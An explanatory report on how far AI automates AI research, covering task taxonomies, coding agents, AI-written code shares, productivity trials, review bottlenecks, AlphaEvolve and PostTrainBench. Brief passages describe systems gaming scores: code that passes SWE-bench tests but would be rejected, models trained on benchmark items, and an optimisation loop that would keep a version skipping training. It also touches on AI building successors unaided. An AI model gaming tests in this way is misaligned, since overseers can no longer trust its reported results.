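# Can AI automate AI research, and why is that different from doing most jobs?

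## AI research, occupations, and what automating them means

Automated AI research and development (automated AI R&D) means using AI systems to do the work of making new ones. At the companies that build the most capable models, AI programs write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test ideas. People still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue, according to *Technical primer*, an introduction to the subject from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

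The idea of automating AI research dates back to at least 1964, when the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that the first machine smarter than a human would set off an "intelligence explosion". *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, quotes him at the start. According to the report, some observers see today's use of AI in research as the early stage of the process Good described, while others compare it to the move from machine code to modern programming languages, or from paper to spreadsheets. Part of that disagreement is about the facts, but a good part arises because people use "automate" both for an AI that suggests a line of code and for one that would replace a company's research staff. The word is ambiguous in the same way in discussions of every other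 occupation.

### How a company makes a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Most are large language models, which are neural networks that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. To build one, engineers first collect huge amounts of text and code, then remove the poor material because training on it makes the model's predictions worse.

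In pre-training, a program runs passages of this text through the network, compares the network's prediction of each next piece with the actual text, and adjusts the network's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to slightly reduce the error, which engineers call the loss. *Understanding AI*, an explainer for programmers, likens this to one big loop that changes the parameters a little on each pass. For a frontier model, the loop runs for weeks or months on thousands of chips.

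Post-training turns the resulting text predictor into something people can use. Engineers train the model further on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training program makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each task needs an "environment", a small simulated workspace containing a problem and a way to score the result. AI already does some of this work. One company employee at the workshop told Toner and colleagues that he had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand environments, far more than he could have built himself. In a technique known as LLM-as-a-judge, language models also grade other models' outputs at massive scale, a job that once required people.

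Evaluation means measuring what the model can do, through benchmarks (fixed sets of problems with scored answers) and tests for dangerous abilities. The infrastructure that supports all of this consists of the clusters of chips, the software that splits one model across them, and the systems that serve the finished model to customers. Researchers also spend much of their effort testing changes on small models before anyone commits to a large training run.

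According to Toner and colleagues, two kinds of staff do most of the technical work. Research scientists propose hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide how to allocate computing power. Research engineers write the code for experiments, monitor them for crashes, fix bugs, build environments and assemble datasets. The two roles overlap. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, draws much the same distinction between engineering and research.

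The boundary of AI R&D is less settled. A company also has to raise money, hire people, and buy or rent chips. Toner and colleagues count designing better hardware as AI R&D insofar as it improves AI. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, excludes chip design and covers only the work of AI researchers and engineers. Any claim about what percentage of AI R&D is done by AI therefore depends on where its author drew the boundary.

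### How labour statistics describe a job

US federal agencies sort workers by the Standard Occupational Classification, which gives every occupation a code and places it in wider groups. "Computer and Information Research Scientists", for example, belong to the group of computer and mathematical occupations. The classification is useful for counting workers and comparing wages, but an occupation's code gives little information about what those workers do each day. For that, economists use O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of about 1,000 occupations, which lists the tasks and skills each one involves. Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues (2026), in *Where can AI be used?*, report that it contains roughly 20,000 work activities.

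Tasks matter because technology seldom takes over a whole occupation at once. Owen, reviewing the economics literature, notes that some tasks in an occupation can change completely while the rest stay the same. He also distinguishes between a machine replacing the worker at a task, making the worker more productive, and lowering the skill the task requires. Studies of how many workers' jobs AI might affect commonly start from O\*NET's lists.

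Cai and colleagues object that many O\*NET tasks combine several activities, which makes it hard to tell which part of a task a given AI tool applies to. They broke the tasks down into 15,989 "atomic" activities, such as "select method", which is part of O\*NET tasks like choosing a banding method to identify pairs of chromosomes.

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, raises a different problem, which is that O\*NET's task descriptions are too broad to track AI's progress in AI research. Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho looked for the O\*NET entry closest to a researcher at a frontier company and chose "Computer and Information Research Scientists", which has 15 tasks. The first is to "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Almost everything an AI engineer does involves software, so this task covers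 fixing a typo in a script and, arguably, working out a new way to train models. An AI system could advance from the first to the second and the entry would still describe its abilities in the same way. Denain, Kwon and Ho do not blame O\*NET for this, since its designers built it to map a whole economy before language models existed. They conclude that AI research needs its own task list.

### Epoch's task list and its scale

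The list they published in June 2026 contains over sixty tasks in six categories. Envisioning, a technology glossary, gives the categories as decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. The categories follow the cycle of a research project, from choosing what to work on to reporting the results. Each category has subcategories. "Run", for example, divides into monitoring runs, keeping the hardware clusters healthy, and keeping the service to customers reliable, and each of those divides into individual tasks.

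Epoch considered arranging its list of tasks by stage of development, with pre-training and post-training as headings. It decided against this because a task such as writing code for experiments would have appeared under every stage, and because real training processes are much messier than the stages suggest. It split a task if AI would plausibly automate the parts at very different times. It split tasks more finely where they require what researchers call taste, such as judging whether a post-training recipe deserves a larger trial, because people disagree most about those tasks.

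Each task has a rating from 0 to 5 for how much of it current AI systems automate. The last column of the table below applies the scale to an invented example, a company that needs a new test of how well its model reads legal contracts.

| Level | Epoch AI's definition, condensed | The contract test at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | AI adds nothing | A researcher writes and grades every question by hand |
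| 1, marginal | Occasional convenience; the work itself does not change | She asks a chatbot what an indemnity clause is |
| 2, assists | Meaningful speed-up on parts; the human mostly drives and reviews everything | AI drafts questions one at a time and she edits each |
| 3, collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction; the human makes the calls and joins the pieces | AI writes a batch of questions and a grading program to her specification; she decides what belongs and assembles the test |
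| 4, leads | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request; the human supervises, corrects and approves | She asks for "a test of contract reading", checks what comes back, returns it once and signs it off |
| 5, autonomous | End to end, with little or no human involvement | AI finds that existing tests omit contracts, then builds the new test and puts it into use |

Anthropic has since rated its own research on this scale. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that no measured area was at level 5.

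The ratings in Epoch's list are its authors' own estimates, which they call quite subjective, and the post appeared in a newsletter whose writers don't necessarily speak for Epoch AI as a whole. Still, the list is useful because forecasters have mostly extrapolated quantities that are easy to measure, such as computing power or the length of task a model can finish, and neither shows which parts of a researcher's work a new model can do. With a task list, someone who sees a benchmark score rise can at least look up which tasks the benchmark covers. An earlier attempt by Owen drew on much less information, dividing AI research work into six areas based on interviews with eight researchers and engineers.

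### What a coding agent is

Much of the recent movement up this scale comes from coding agents. A coding agent is a language model, which by itself only produces text, run in a loop with tools so that it can edit files, execute code, read the result and try again.

An ordinary program, often called a scaffold, runs the loop. It sends the model the task and a description of the available tools, such as opening a file, changing a line, or running a command. The model replies with the tool to use and the details. The scaffold executes that command on a computer and adds the output, which may be an error message, to a record of the session. It then sends the updated record to the model, which produces the next command. This repeats until the model marks the task as finished or the session hits a limit on time or money. Some scaffolds add a working memory, or a planning step that breaks a large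 task into smaller ones.

Anthropic gives each new Claude model a test that shows the loop in a simple form. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and is told to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites part of the code, runs it, times it, and repeats. When a change breaks a check, the resulting error goes into the record that Claude works from on its next attempt.

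An engineer using an early chatbot copied the code it suggested into an editor, ran it, and pasted the error back into the chat. Anthropic dates this way of working to 2023–2025. Its agents now run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents.

In ordinary use, the loop changes the code on disk and the record of the session, but not the model's parameters. An agent that speeds up a training program therefore doesn't make itself more capable, though engineers may use the faster program to train a more capable model later.

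### Four claims about automation

A statement that AI "automates" AI research, or any other work, can mean at least four things:

- AI helps with a task, and a person does it faster or better as a result. Levels 1 to 3 of Epoch's scale describe this.
- AI does a task, from a general request to a finished result. This is level 4, where a person still supervises and approves, or level 5, where hardly anyone does.
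- AI does every task of a job, so that an employer no longer needs a person in it.
- AI builds its successor unaided.

Published definitions differ in how much of the work AI must do. Toner and colleagues use "automated AI R&D" for any use of AI that accelerates progress in the field, which would include an engineer using a good autocomplete tool. The phrase "recursive self-improvement" is used even more loosely. AISI reserves it for full automation of the process, with no human intervention needed, and Anthropic for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, RAND Corporation, 2026) applies it to AI systems that begin contributing to their own improvement. By RAND's definition, one could argue that recursive self-improvement is already under way, whereas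 nobody has reported it in AISI's sense. In the strict sense, an AI system builds a more capable successor, which does the same in turn, without human work. This sense is more useful because the word "automation" does not already cover it.

While a large model trains, someone has to monitor the loss, the error logs and the state of the chips. Hardware fails, and larger jobs are more exposed to failures. The engineer on duty replaces failed machines, restarts the run from the last saved copy, and investigates when the loss jumps. Epoch's list describes this work as catching problems as they emerge and returning the run to a healthy course. Owen's interviewees thought it was one of the easier parts of AI research to automate because it is repetitive and time-consuming, though they added that it may need high reliability.

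A language model can help with this task by summarising a night's logs and pointing to the line where the trouble began. AI can also do substantial parts of the task itself. Anthropic describes an incident in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the cluster. Claude worked through the running jobs, testing one setting at a time, and found the obscure debugging flag responsible. It then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while Anthropic says the work would normally take two to three days. This is the company's own account of a single success, chosen as an illustration, so it shows that an agent can do such work but not how often it would succeed.

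Even if agents did all such monitoring without fail, the engineer would still have a job. *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course notes, gives an example from the training of OPT-175B, a language model from Meta. Live monitoring of the loss and other measures revealed major problems in an early full-scale run, and the team chose to end it and go in a different direction. The readings showed that something was wrong, but the team had to decide whether to abandon a costly run and what to try instead, based on what else it believed about the model and what it could afford. The team also wasted some early tuning runs for the same model because it only later discovered a bug in the code that divided the model's arithmetic among chips. Preventing that kind of waste is a separate task, which requires writing tests before the run starts.

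An agent that keeps a training run working properly is even further from building its successor unaided, although the model being trained may well replace the agent's own. People chose the new model's design and training data, decided what the run was for, and will decide whether the result is good enough to release. Sarma and colleagues report that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. They also find that companies do not systematically report how much of their research is done by AI, so the first finding may not hold for undisclosed systems.

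The four claims may not come true in order, and each job AI takes over may not bring it closer to building a successor without human help. An AI system that did everything a research engineer does would still depend on people to buy the chips and pay for the electricity. AI systems might also not need to do everything human researchers do. Researchers at Epoch point out that AI systems might never need to write memos summarising their findings if they can communicate in other ways. They also allow that future systems could make progress by methods unlike those of present research, in which case a list of what people do now would not include them.

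## Writing the code that AI systems are made of

Every stage of making a model depends on code, and Anthropic and Google report that AI now writes most of their new lines of code. Following a single change shows how much of an engineer's job that covers.

### From request to merge

Suppose a training program reports one average loss, and an engineer wants separate figures for web pages, books and code. She writes the request as an issue (an entry in the project's list of things to fix or add) and assigns it to a coding agent. The agent works on its own copy of the repository (the project's full collection of files). It finds where the program calculates the loss, edits that file, adds a test and runs it.

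Once the test passes, the agent opens a pull request, a proposal to add its edits to the shared code. The pull request shows every line added or removed. Automated checks build the program and run the rest of the project's tests. At Anthropic, a separate Claude reviewer also reads each proposed change for bugs and security flaws.

A mistake can remain after all of this. Suppose the agent averages the loss over documents while the rest of the program averages over words, which gives short documents too much weight. The code still runs, and the agent's own test passes because it is based on the same assumption. A colleague who knows how the team uses these numbers may notice the problem and leave a comment, and the agent then revises the code. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026), which examines issues that developers assigned to GitHub's coding agent, calls such a round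 a "human-AI loop" and treats one or two per pull request as typical.

When the colleague is satisfied, she approves the request and the change is merged into the shared code. Many teams keep that code on a protected branch, which blocks a merge until a reviewer has approved it or a required check has passed. If the change later causes problems, someone reverts it, restoring the earlier version.

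A person therefore makes the request, comments on the code and approves it. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points to a weakness in these controls, which software teams designed for human authors. A reviewer could ask a human author six months later why he averaged over documents, but an agent's session ends when the work does, so the reviewer can't go back and ask it.

Engineers also choose which changes to hand over to AI. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025). They tended to delegate work that was easy to check, self-contained or dull, and to keep design decisions that depended on knowing the organisation. One described a "cold start problem", in which explaining to Claude everything the engineer knew about the team's code would take longer than making the change by hand.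 More than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work, although some may have taken the phrase to mean work that needs no checking. They were using Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, which Anthropic has since replaced with much stronger models, so their answers are a less accurate guide to how engineers delegate today.

### What the code shares count

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. Before February 2025, when the company released its coding agent Claude Code as a research preview, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic counts the lines merged into production that it can attribute to Claude. It considers the resulting share a cautious estimate because its attribution system misses some of Claude's lines and the lines not attributed to Claude include files that other programs generated. The company's leaders have publicly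 put the share at 90% or more, but their figure includes scripts and experimental code, much of which never reaches production.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced in April 2026 that 75% of the company's new code is AI-generated. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that the share was 25% in October 2024 and 50% in autumn 2025, and that human developers review the code. The announcement doesn't define "AI-generated", which could cover anything from an autocompleted word to a whole program.

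In *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*, Google researchers Tran, Lewis and colleagues (2026) followed 3.52 million code changes at a large, unnamed company. The company's editing tools record the origin of every byte (roughly, every character) as it is written, so nobody has to guess which code came from a model. Across the main programming languages, the AI share of code rose from 29% in April 2025 to 69% in March 2026. This resembles the trend Google has announced, though the researchers do not present their method as the source of Google's 75% figure.

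Their AI category includes an agent's work on a whole feature, but also inline completions, where a programmer types half a line and accepts the AI's ending, and "smart pasting", where a tool adapts copied code to its new surroundings. A programmer who made every decision and accepted every completion would be counted as having written little of her own code. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in April 2025 that AI had written 20% to 30% of the code in some projects. As *Agentic process evidence* notes, his figure and Google's aren't the same measurement, so they can't be used to rank the two companies.

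According to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*, Pichai has since called the number "meaningless" on a podcast because AI now influences every part of the code that Google's engineers touch.

Even a perfect count of the lines an agent wrote would not measure its share of the work. If an engineer spends a day finding the cause of a crash, fixes it with ten lines and asks an agent for ninety lines of tests, the agent gets credit for 90% of the change. The count omits the day of investigation and the decision that this crash mattered more than the other open problems, because neither produced any lines.

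AI also tends to write longer changes. In Tran and colleagues' data, the median AI-generated C++ change had 89 lines, compared with 33 for the median human-written one. AI's share of the work will therefore usually look larger when measured in lines than in changes.

Figures from Google DeepMind, Google's AI research division, show that AI can write most of the code while completing few changes on its own. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), a Russian news article on DeepMind's safety report for its Gemini 4 Argon model, says that AI writes more than 75% of the division's production code. In September 2026, engineers handed only 11.9% of pull requests (proposed code changes) entirely to an agent, up from 7.5% in April. The other 88% or so needed a person's edits, and a person checks every change before release.

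The 11.9% has been reported in different ways. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese survey of research on self-improving AI, describes it as the share of Google's pull requests with very little human interaction. This description is looser than "entirely handed over" and applies to a larger company. "Entirely handed over" describes who did the work, while "little interaction" could also describe a change that someone specified carefully and then approved at a glance. Both accounts are second-hand, so the percentage is more certain than what it measures. On either reading, people still work on most of the changes in an organisation where AI writes three quarters of the code.

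### Eight times as many lines

The number of lines each Anthropic engineer merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026 as agents worked for longer without help. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines per day as in 2024. (The introduction to Anthropic's essay gives the baseline as 2021–2025, which would be a higher bar, since output was already rising in 2025.)

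Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. The company also says it does not reward staff for lines of code, which removes one reason to write more code than needed.

If an Anthropic engineer now merges eight lines of code for every one in 2024, and Claude writes 80% of them, then about 6.4 of the eight are Claude's and 1.6 come from elsewhere. That remainder is larger than the engineer's entire output in 2024. But it includes automatically generated files and lines of Claude's that the attribution system missed, so people aren't necessarily typing more than before, and one employee had not written any code for about five months. Still, most of Claude's share is additional code, and we can't tell from the percentage how much human writing it replaced.

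Some of the additional code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. Respondents to Anthropic's 2025 survey said this was true of 27% of their Claude-assisted work, including data dashboards, extra tests and small tools. In a larger example from April 2026, Claude produced over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's customer-facing service by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. No employer would have assigned someone to that for four years, so the fixes made the service more reliable for customers but didn't save four years of work.

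Anthropic also tracks how often its agents succeed. It classifies the task in each Claude Code session as trivial, routine, substantial or open-ended, and another copy of Claude judges whether the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

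If the judging method stayed the same, it is hard to explain such a large rise by a lenient judge alone. The success rate itself is less certain than its upward trend, because Claude is grading Claude, and a session may pass when the user overlooks an error and so doesn't correct it. Anthropic also warns that shifts in workload can move the rate in the short term. Engineers who trust the agent more will also give it harder problems, which would make the true improvement larger than the measured one. In the remaining quarter of open-ended sessions, someone still had to correct, finish or abandon the work.

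### Do developers finish sooner?

Lines of code and session scores don't show how long the same work would have taken without AI. Measuring that requires a comparison group. METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, ran the best-known trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for years. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one.

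The developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and after finishing they still believed it had made them 20% faster. The slowdown is less relevant now because the tools date from early 2025, before most of the rise in Anthropic's output. But developers' sense of having saved time is no more trustworthy now than it was then, and many claims about AI coding rely on it.

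In its 2025 report, Anthropic acknowledged METR's trial and offered an explanation for its own staff's better results. AI did badly in the trial on large, complicated projects that the developers already knew well, and Anthropic's engineers said they kept that kind of work for themselves. Choosing the right tasks may therefore account for part of their gain. This is reasonable, but METR's developers were also free not to use AI on the tasks where it was allowed, and they evidently did not know when to avoid it.

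METR ran another trial with newer tools and reported the results in February 2026. Developers who returned from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, while new recruits took 4% less. Both uncertainty ranges included no effect. The randomised design had also begun to fail, because people willing to work without AI were getting harder to find and many participants withheld tasks they did not want to do without it. Those were probably the tasks where AI helped most, so the trial likely understated the benefit.

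Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases (versions of programs published for others to use) by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to a September 2026 MIT Sloan article, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* The 180% figure is the top of a range, and much of the new code may improve things that users never notice, so these results don't show that five sixths of it was wasted. But anyone who treats an eightfold rise in lines of code as an eightfold rise in useful software has to explain why releases rose so much less than coding activity in this study.

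### Review becomes the slow step

One explanation is that somebody has to read the code. As Anthropic merged more of it, human review became a bottleneck. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. Google Cloud reports the same shift in its Office of the CTO. An engineer there spent days working on a new feature with an agent and produced a pull request too large for any single reviewer to grasp. When the team tried to split it up, they found that their usual procedure could not handle the volume.

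Data from outside the AI companies are consistent with this. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites Faros AI's data on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual developers kept their productivity gains, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than those gains. Faros sells engineering analytics, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, and its customers are not a random sample of software teams.

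Tran and colleagues found that, during review, AI-generated C++ changes attracted 1.39 times as many comments as human-written ones and 1.92 times as many threads that the author had to resolve before submitting. They also took 1.19 times as long to merge and failed to build about 1.3 times as often. These comparisons don't adjust for length, and the median AI-generated change was 2.7 times as long as the median human-written one. Reviewers therefore had more to read, but may not have found more to object to per line.

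Once merged, the AI-generated changes did slightly better than human-written ones on one measure, as developers reverted them about 0.9 times as often. Pichai has likewise cited a one-third fall in rollbacks at Google. Reviewers therefore do not seem to be missing large numbers of serious errors. The problems Tran and colleagues found were smaller and slower to appear. AI-generated code contained its own loops where a programmer would more often call a shared library that specialists had already optimised, and it made more unnecessary copies of data. Over the year, computing use grew about 5% more in functions that AI had mostly written than in human-written ones, and memory use about 8% more. A few per cent is a significant expense for a company that runs the same code on a huge number of machines. The researchers partly corrected the problem by telling the model which inefficiencies to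 avoid, which cut the relevant warnings by 11% on 50 test functions.

When code arrives faster than people can read it, they can fall behind or read less carefully, and both seem to be happening in open-source AI software. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) covers all 33,228 merged pull requests in vLLM and SGLang, two programs that serve language models to users. Comments became denser as AI tools spread, and people, not bots, accounted for an estimated 80–85% of the increase. The projects merged changes at a high rate, but the slowest changes still took a long time. The study is descriptive, and growing communities of contributors could have produced the same pattern without AI.

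*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people were reviewing code less thoroughly across a much broader set of AI projects, from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's output of code rose by 183%, while the share of merged pull requests formally reviewed by another person fell and reviewers left fewer comments per thousand lines. The decline affected pull requests with and without traces of AI. Reviewers may be short of time for all pull requests, or much of the supposedly human code may have been written by AI, since the researchers could trace AI use in only 17% of pull requests and regard that as a minimum.

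AI can also do some of the code review. Anthropic ran its automated reviewer over past changes and found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. That is useful, because the engineers who wrote and approved the code had missed all of those bugs, but the tool would still have missed the other two thirds. A company that dropped human review because of this result would be relying on one copy of Claude to catch another's mistakes, and both may well miss the same bugs.

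People also do most of the upkeep. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) tracked who later modified code that agents had written. People made 88.6% of the later modifications to code from agents working under human supervision, and 85.7% of those to code by Devin, a more autonomous agent. Some of those people were surely using AI without leaving a trace. When the researchers attributed to agents any commit that credits a coding agent as co-author, the human share for all agent code fell from 87.7% to 83.7%. The results also depend on what is counted, since agents made 14.3% of modifications to Devin's code but 25.5% of the follow-up pull requests.

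Agent-written code also varies from one agent to another. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed pull requests from five commercial agents and from people in the same repositories for 90 days after merging. On several measures of quality and maintenance, the agents differed more from one another than from the people. A company's experience may therefore depend as much on which agent it uses as on whether it uses one.

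### When passing the tests was the goal

SWE-bench was for years the standard measure of AI coding. Each problem gives a model an open-source codebase and a real bug report, and the model has to write a change that fixes the bug. The change succeeds if it passes the project's own tests, and no reviewer judges the code. In about two years, models' scores rose from the low single digits to near the maximum. Most model developers reported results on SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 problems that human programmers had checked.

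*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (METR, 2026) examined whether project maintainers would accept AI-generated code that passes the benchmark's tests. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-generated pull requests. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed, even after METR adjusted for maintainers also rejecting some human fixes that their projects had once accepted. The agents, which dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, got one attempt each and could not respond to comments. In ordinary use, an agent could revise its code after a maintainer objected, and some of the rejected changes would eventually be merged. The study is therefore better evidence of how much reviewers still have to resolve after the tests pass than of the best an agent can do.

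Some of the tests also rejected correct solutions. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had tests with this flaw. It also found that leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability, and stopped using it to track progress.

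## Improving programs and training models against a fixed score

A change to a program can pass every test and still be unwanted by the program's maintainers. In some parts of AI development, what an engineer can measure is closer to what she wants. For example, a training program that produces the same model in half the time lowers the cost of training. For work like this, a person supplies a program and a way to score it, and an AI system can then run hundreds of experiments without further help.

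### Propose, run, score, keep the best

Most of these systems follow some version of one loop:

```
programs = [starting program and its score]
repeat until the time or money runs out:
    pick one or more good programs from the list
    ask a language model to change them
    run the new program
    if it passes the correctness checks:
        score it
        add it to the list if the score is good enough
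return the program with the best score
```

Say the starting program trains a small model in 100 seconds. The language model rewrites it to load the data in larger chunks, the new version takes 90 seconds, and the loop keeps it. The next version crashes, so the loop drops it. Another version takes only 50 seconds because it skips half the training, and a check on the finished model's accuracy rejects it. Without that check, the loop would have kept it as the new best program.

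A loop that keeps only the best program can get stuck, because some rewrites make a program slower at first and faster only after several further changes. The loop discards the slower version before those changes can be made. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, therefore keeps a population of programs. A language model changes some of the better ones, and an evaluator scores the results. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this process to natural selection. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), AlphaEvolve also preserves variety in properties such as program length, which helps stop near-copies of one solution from taking over the population.

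Computer scientists have evolved programs since at least the 1980s. A language model makes the search more efficient because it can suggest changes that a programmer might plausibly try, where older methods mostly altered code at random. The models and the search around them have also improved. FunSearch, DeepMind's 2023 predecessor to AlphaEvolve, needed millions of attempts per problem, while AlphaEvolve needs thousands. *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (Davis, 2025), an otherwise rather sceptical review, calls this improvement remarkable and unexpected.

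### What AlphaEvolve changed at Google

A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a chip. Training a language model mostly involves multiplying huge grids of numbers, which are too big for a chip's fastest memory. The kernel therefore has to split each multiplication into smaller pieces, and its speed depends on how it splits them. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split the work for one important kernel in Gemini, Google's main family of models. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports that this made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

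The two percentages differ because the kernel accounts for only a small part of the training run. A kernel that runs 23% faster takes about 81% of its former time (1/1.23), a saving of 19%. If that saving shortened the whole run by 1%, the kernel must have taken up about 5% of it. One per cent of a frontier training run still costs a lot of money. Google DeepMind also says that optimising a kernel now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of work by experts.

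AlphaEvolve also sped up FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for the step in which a model relates each word to the others, by up to 32.5%. It simplified a circuit in one of Google's upcoming AI chips and wrote a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources, and it had already been in use for over a year when Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve.

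All these figures come from the company. Davis found them impressive but said Google DeepMind had published too little for him to judge them in depth. He asked how much human time and computing power the results had taken, and how many attempts had failed. Without those numbers, an outsider can't tell how often AlphaEvolve is likely to work for a new user.

People have to write the problem statement, the starting program and the evaluator. Google DeepMind says it set up most of its experiments on open mathematical problems within hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which examines how people use AlphaEvolve for mathematics, reports that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and the scoring that led the system to valid solutions. Both accounts can be true, because an expert can write an evaluator in an afternoon and then learn from the first strange results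 what she forgot to rule out.

She also has to choose what to count. AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications of single numbers, one fewer than the previous method needed. Davis points out that the new method uses complex numbers, and that multiplying two complex numbers takes three ordinary multiplications. If the matrices contain only ordinary numbers, as they often do, the new method could need from 50 to 144 ordinary multiplications. AlphaEvolve improved the score, but Davis doubts the result has much practical value.

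Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in their technical paper *AlphaEvolve* that the system cut the training time of Gemini, the language model it runs on, by 1%. Faster training does not make Gemini more capable, and halving the training time would take 69 successive cuts of 1%.

Larger gains are possible where experts have done less tuning. The aggregator daily.dev, summarizing a later Google DeepMind update, reports that the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its models. Klarna's code probably had more room for improvement than Gemini's.

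### From 3 times faster to 52 times faster

Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Inefficiency in the starting code matters even more for interpreting this test. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster, and says Claude became "superhuman" at this part of research in under a year.

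Anthropic warns against reading these multiples as real-world training speed-ups, because their size depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. If a program spends 51 of its 52 minutes on avoidable work, an excellent engineer can make it 52 times faster. If other engineers have already cut that waste to two minutes, the same engineer can make it only 3 times faster. A frontier company's training code has had years of such attention, and AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

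The comparison between Claude models is more informative than the comparison with people, because every model takes the same test. The average speed-up rose about 17-fold in eleven months, which is too large a change to attribute to chance. The human figure covers at most one long working day, so it doesn't show how far a specialist would get in a week, or whether she would eventually find the same improvements as Claude.

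### Agents that train models

To make a better model, rather than just the same one with less compute, an agent has to change what or how the model learns. It can only score such a change by training a model and testing it.

Autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026, keeps costs down by working at a small scale. A coding agent edits a short program that trains a small language model on a single chip. Each trial lasts five minutes, and the agent keeps an edit if the trained model predicts unseen text better. The human baseline is the program Karpathy supplied. An agent can try around a hundred ideas overnight, but the short trials favour changes that help early in training, some of which will not help in a run that lasts for weeks.

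*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a task closer to what AI companies do. An agent receives a small pre-trained model, a benchmark on which to improve the model, internet access, and ten hours on one H100, a high-end Nvidia chip. It gets no starter code or training data, and it may use any method as long as it does not train on the test questions or submit a different model. The study pairs four base models with seven benchmarks, for 28 combinations. Its human baseline consists of the developers' official post-trained versions of the same kinds of models.

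In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, at writing short programs. Claude searched the web for training data, wrote a filter to remove test questions, and started training on about 203,000 examples, which would have taken nearly fifteen hours. The training hit a time limit when Claude had less than four hours left, so Claude cut the data to 20,000 examples and trained again. It then repaired a missing configuration file, ran one more round with 30,000 examples, and finished with a model that solved 37.3% of the problems, up from none. Using Claude cost $4.62, not counting the chip.

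The best agent in the study, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models before post-training and 51.1% for the official versions. Progress had been fast. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%. The average gives more weight to benchmarks on which official post-training gained less, so a point on graduate-level science questions counts about three times as much as a point on function calling, where a model has to write a correct command for another program.

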